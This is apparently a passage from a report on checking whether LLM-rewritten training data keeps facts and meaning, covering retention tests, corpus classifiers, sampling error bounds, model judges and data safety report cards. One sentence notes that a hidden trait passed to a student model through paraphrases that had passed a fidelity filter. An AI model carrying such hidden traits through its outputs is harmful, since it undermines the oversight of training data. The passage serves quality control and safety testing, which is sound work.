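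The error rates might be higher in an ordinary pipeline. El-Haj had already regenerated refusals, summaries and outputs that substantially changed the meaning, and a native speaker had reviewed the replacements. The posts were also short, averaging 13 words, and a model can make many more errors when rewriting a web page. But the dialect versions required changing the variety of Arabic as well as removing the abuse, so detoxification may not have caused all their errors.

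### Testing fidelity by training a model

A developer can also train a student on the rewrites and ask it about the sources. If a is the student's accuracy, the share of learnable information that survives rewriting is

retention = (a(rewritten) − a(neither)) / (a(original) − a(neither))

where "neither" refers to the same model trained on neither version. Without that baseline, knowledge the model already had would look like knowledge preserved by the rewriter.

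The fictional companies in Jiang and colleagues' privacy experiment suit this test well, because no model could have learned facts about them beforehand. Accuracy on public facts fell from 32% to 25%. If a model trained on neither version would score about zero, retention was 78%.

Accuracy on private facts fell to zero, as intended, but the student may still have given false answers. The rewriter was prompted to replace private information with specific, realistic alternatives instead of placeholders, and in one example it changed the incoming chief executive's name from Samuel Chen to Isabella Rodriguez. A student that learned the new name would score zero on the private question while confidently giving a false answer. Such an answer is harmless only if the company is invented, so a test of this kind should count false answers separately from admissions of ignorance.

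The quiz for the detoxified 4chan posts is much weaker evidence. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned a small Gemini model on the rewrites, and it answered 92% of 5,000 questions correctly. Before fine-tuning, it had answered 88% correctly, according to an online summary of the work. The 88% figure is second-hand and matches a score from the privacy test, so it may be a copying error. If it is right, the model could already answer most of the questions, and fine-tuning reduced its errors by about a third.

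The rewriter also wrote the quiz, from the facts it had listed before rewriting each exchange. The quiz had no questions about facts missing from that list, so losing them couldn't lower the score. It didn't test opinions either. In a fairer version, a person or an unrelated model would write the questions from the originals, include some about who believes what, and keep them all hidden from the rewriter. Jiang and colleagues could also have trained a student on the original posts to show how much can be learned from this material.

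The Kimi Team ran a similar test with SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They trained an early version of their model on encyclopaedia text in three ways.

| Training data | Passes through the data | Accuracy on SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 10 | 23.8% |
| One rephrased version | 10 | 27.4% |
| Ten rephrased versions | 1 | 28.9% |

The rephrased versions must have kept many facts, or accuracy would have fallen. But the test doesn't measure the rewriter's error rate. A rewriter that corrupted one fact in a hundred could still raise the score if it made the other 99 easier to learn.

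### Testing the corpus as a whole

Some effects are visible only across many documents. To look for them, a developer can train a classifier to tell originals from rewrites, using equal numbers of each. If p(y) and q(y) are the probabilities of text y among the originals and the rewrites, the best possible accuracy is

accuracy = ½ + ½d, where d = ½ Σ |p(y) − q(y)|

The distance d is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Any classifier's accuracy gives a lower limit on d, apart from sampling error. If it is right 90% of the time on new documents, d is at least 0.8. Both versions of a document should go into the same set, training or test, so that the classifier can't rely on having seen the subject in training.

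A developer can test for unneeded changes by training a classifier to distinguish original posts from rewritten ones. This should be easy for toxic posts, because the rewriter removed the slurs. The test is more informative on civil posts, which the rewriter should have returned unchanged. Accuracy reliably above 50% on those posts is a sign of unnecessary editing. The developer can then check which features the classifier relies on, such as missing contractions, and run the test separately for each dialect.

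An accuracy near 50% is less informative, because the classifier may be weak. Ready-made detectors of machine-written text are a poor substitute for one trained on the rewriter's own output. Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) observe that many detectors are claimed to be at least 99% accurate, but that few are evaluated on shared tests, and that those tests are too easy. Their benchmark, RAID, has more than six million generated texts and covers variations that earlier tests lacked, such as different sampling strategies and deliberate attempts to evade detection.

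In a related test, Jiang and colleagues prompted Gemini Pro 1.5 to detect machine-written replies. It missed 4.2% of a small Gemini model's replies before the small model trained on the rewritten 4chan posts, and 31% after. This suggests that the rewrites kept some of the posters' conversational style. A detector trained for the purpose might have caught more.

El-Haj used word patterns to check whether each rewrite was in the right variety of Arabic. The Modern Standard Arabic and Egyptian versions most resembled reference texts in those varieties, but GPT-5's Gulf and Levantine versions were closer to the Egyptian texts than to the Gulf and Levantine ones. El-Haj cautions that differences in subject and shared vocabulary affect this measure, and the human raters didn't judge dialect.

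Another corpus-level test measures how well students predict human text that neither of them has seen. The developer trains two small models in the same way, one on the original corpus and one on the rewritten one. For each topic or dialect g, the cost of rewriting is the difference in average loss:

gap(g) = loss(rewritten, g) − loss(original, g)

Suppose the gap is 0.01 for standard English, which makes up 98% of the test text, and 0.40 for a dialect that makes up the rest. The overall gap is only 0.018, a 1.8% rise in perplexity, but perplexity on the dialect has risen by 49%. A student trained on detoxified text should also become worse at predicting slurs, so the developer needs to leave slurs out of the calculation.

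Corpus-level tests can't replace comparing individual rewrites with their sources. For example, if half the councillors in a corpus voted for a tram line and half against, a rewriter could reverse every vote without changing the overall proportions. Every report would then be false, but a classifier could still miss the errors.

### How many documents to check

People can read only a small sample of a large corpus. If a share p of the rewrites contain a serious error, the chance that n randomly chosen ones are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest error rate that is still plausible after a clean sample:

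(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

A developer who checks 3,000 rewrites and finds no errors can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.1%. A corpus of 100 million rewrites could still contain up to about 100,000 errors. To lower that limit to 1,000, people would have to check 300,000 rewrites without finding an error.

One error among the 3,000 documents raises the limit to about 158,000. If the reviewers find no errors but would notice only two thirds of any that were there, the limit is 150,000. The sample is also too small to give a precise error rate for small groups. If 1% of the corpus is in a particular dialect, about 30 of the sampled documents will be in it, and the error rate for that dialect could be almost 10% even if the reviewers find no errors in those 30. The developer can avoid this by drawing a separate sample for each dialect and sensitive subject.

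Frequent errors are much easier to detect than rare ones. If 10% of rewrites contain an error, which is within the range that El-Haj's raters found for changed meaning, a sample of 30 has about a 96% chance of including at least one. It therefore makes sense to read a few dozen rewrites before a large run, and to check larger samples only for rewriters that pass.

A model judge can check far more documents, but the developer has to correct for its mistakes. If the judge flags a share s of bad rewrites and a share f of good ones, the true error rate is

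error rate = (share flagged − f) / (s − f)

People can estimate s and f by labelling a sample of the judge's verdicts. If the judge flags 6% of the corpus, with s = 80% and f = 3%, the error rate is about 3.9%. It would be 5.1% if f were 2%, and 2.6% if f were 4%. This uncertainty is tolerable when errors are common. But to confirm an error rate of 0.1%, the developer would need to know f to within a small fraction of a percentage point, which again requires a very large sample labelled by people.

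### What text comparison can't detect

A rewrite that matches its source perfectly will repeat the source's errors, such as a wrong date for a vote in a forum post. Meaning can also depend on context outside the document. A sarcastic reply may look sincere without the message it answers, and El-Haj warns that high similarity doesn't guarantee that a rewrite has preserved sarcasm, humour or subtle stance.

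Documents that the rewriter refused have no rewrite to compare, so a check of finished pairs misses them. Comparing texts also cannot rule out hidden traits, since a preference for dolphins passed to a student model through paraphrases that had met a strict fidelity filter.

Developers also need to test the rewriter itself. They can give every new version the same set of documents, with known facts and opinions, and include civil posts that should come back unchanged. They can also ask the rewriter questions to check its political leanings and its willingness to help with crimes. These tests can't prove that a rewriter has no harmful traits, but they may reveal one before it affects millions of documents.

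### Records and report cards

Most of these checks are impossible if the developer throws away the originals, and an error found later is much harder to trace without a log of how each rewrite was made.

| Record | What it allows |
|---|---|
| The original, linked to its rewrite | Repeating the comparison when better tools appear, or rewriting the document again |
| The prompt, rewriter version and sampling settings | Finding every document affected by a faulty prompt or model |
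| The classifier score that led to the rewrite | Measuring how often harmless text was flagged in each dialect |
| Refusals, failed checks and deleted documents | Counting losses that leave no pair to compare |

For a corpus like SafeWeb, the log should also include the format the software picked for each page. If the conversations between parent and child turned out to lose most dates, the developer could then redo those pages as textbook chapters and leave the rest alone. Originals may contain private data or dangerous instructions, so they need restricted access and must stay out of the training data. Deleting the originals would be safer for privacy but would make mistakes permanent. El-Haj also cautions that detoxification can remove important evidence of abuse.

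People outside the company usually can't inspect the original texts, so they depend on what it publishes. Maini and colleagues propose that every dataset should come with a Data Safety Report Card. The card gives the dataset's safety score and the frequency of harmful text in categories from a taxonomy by the industry group MLCommons. Developers could use it to compare datasets before training.

Both entries measure harm, so a corpus of polite but false text could do well on them. For a rewritten corpus, the card would also need to name the rewriter and give the number of documents rewritten, refused and dropped on each subject. It could also report the share of claims kept and added, the size of the human-checked sample, and the error rate that sample rules out. Another developer could use those figures to decide whether the corpus is accurate enough for a particular use.
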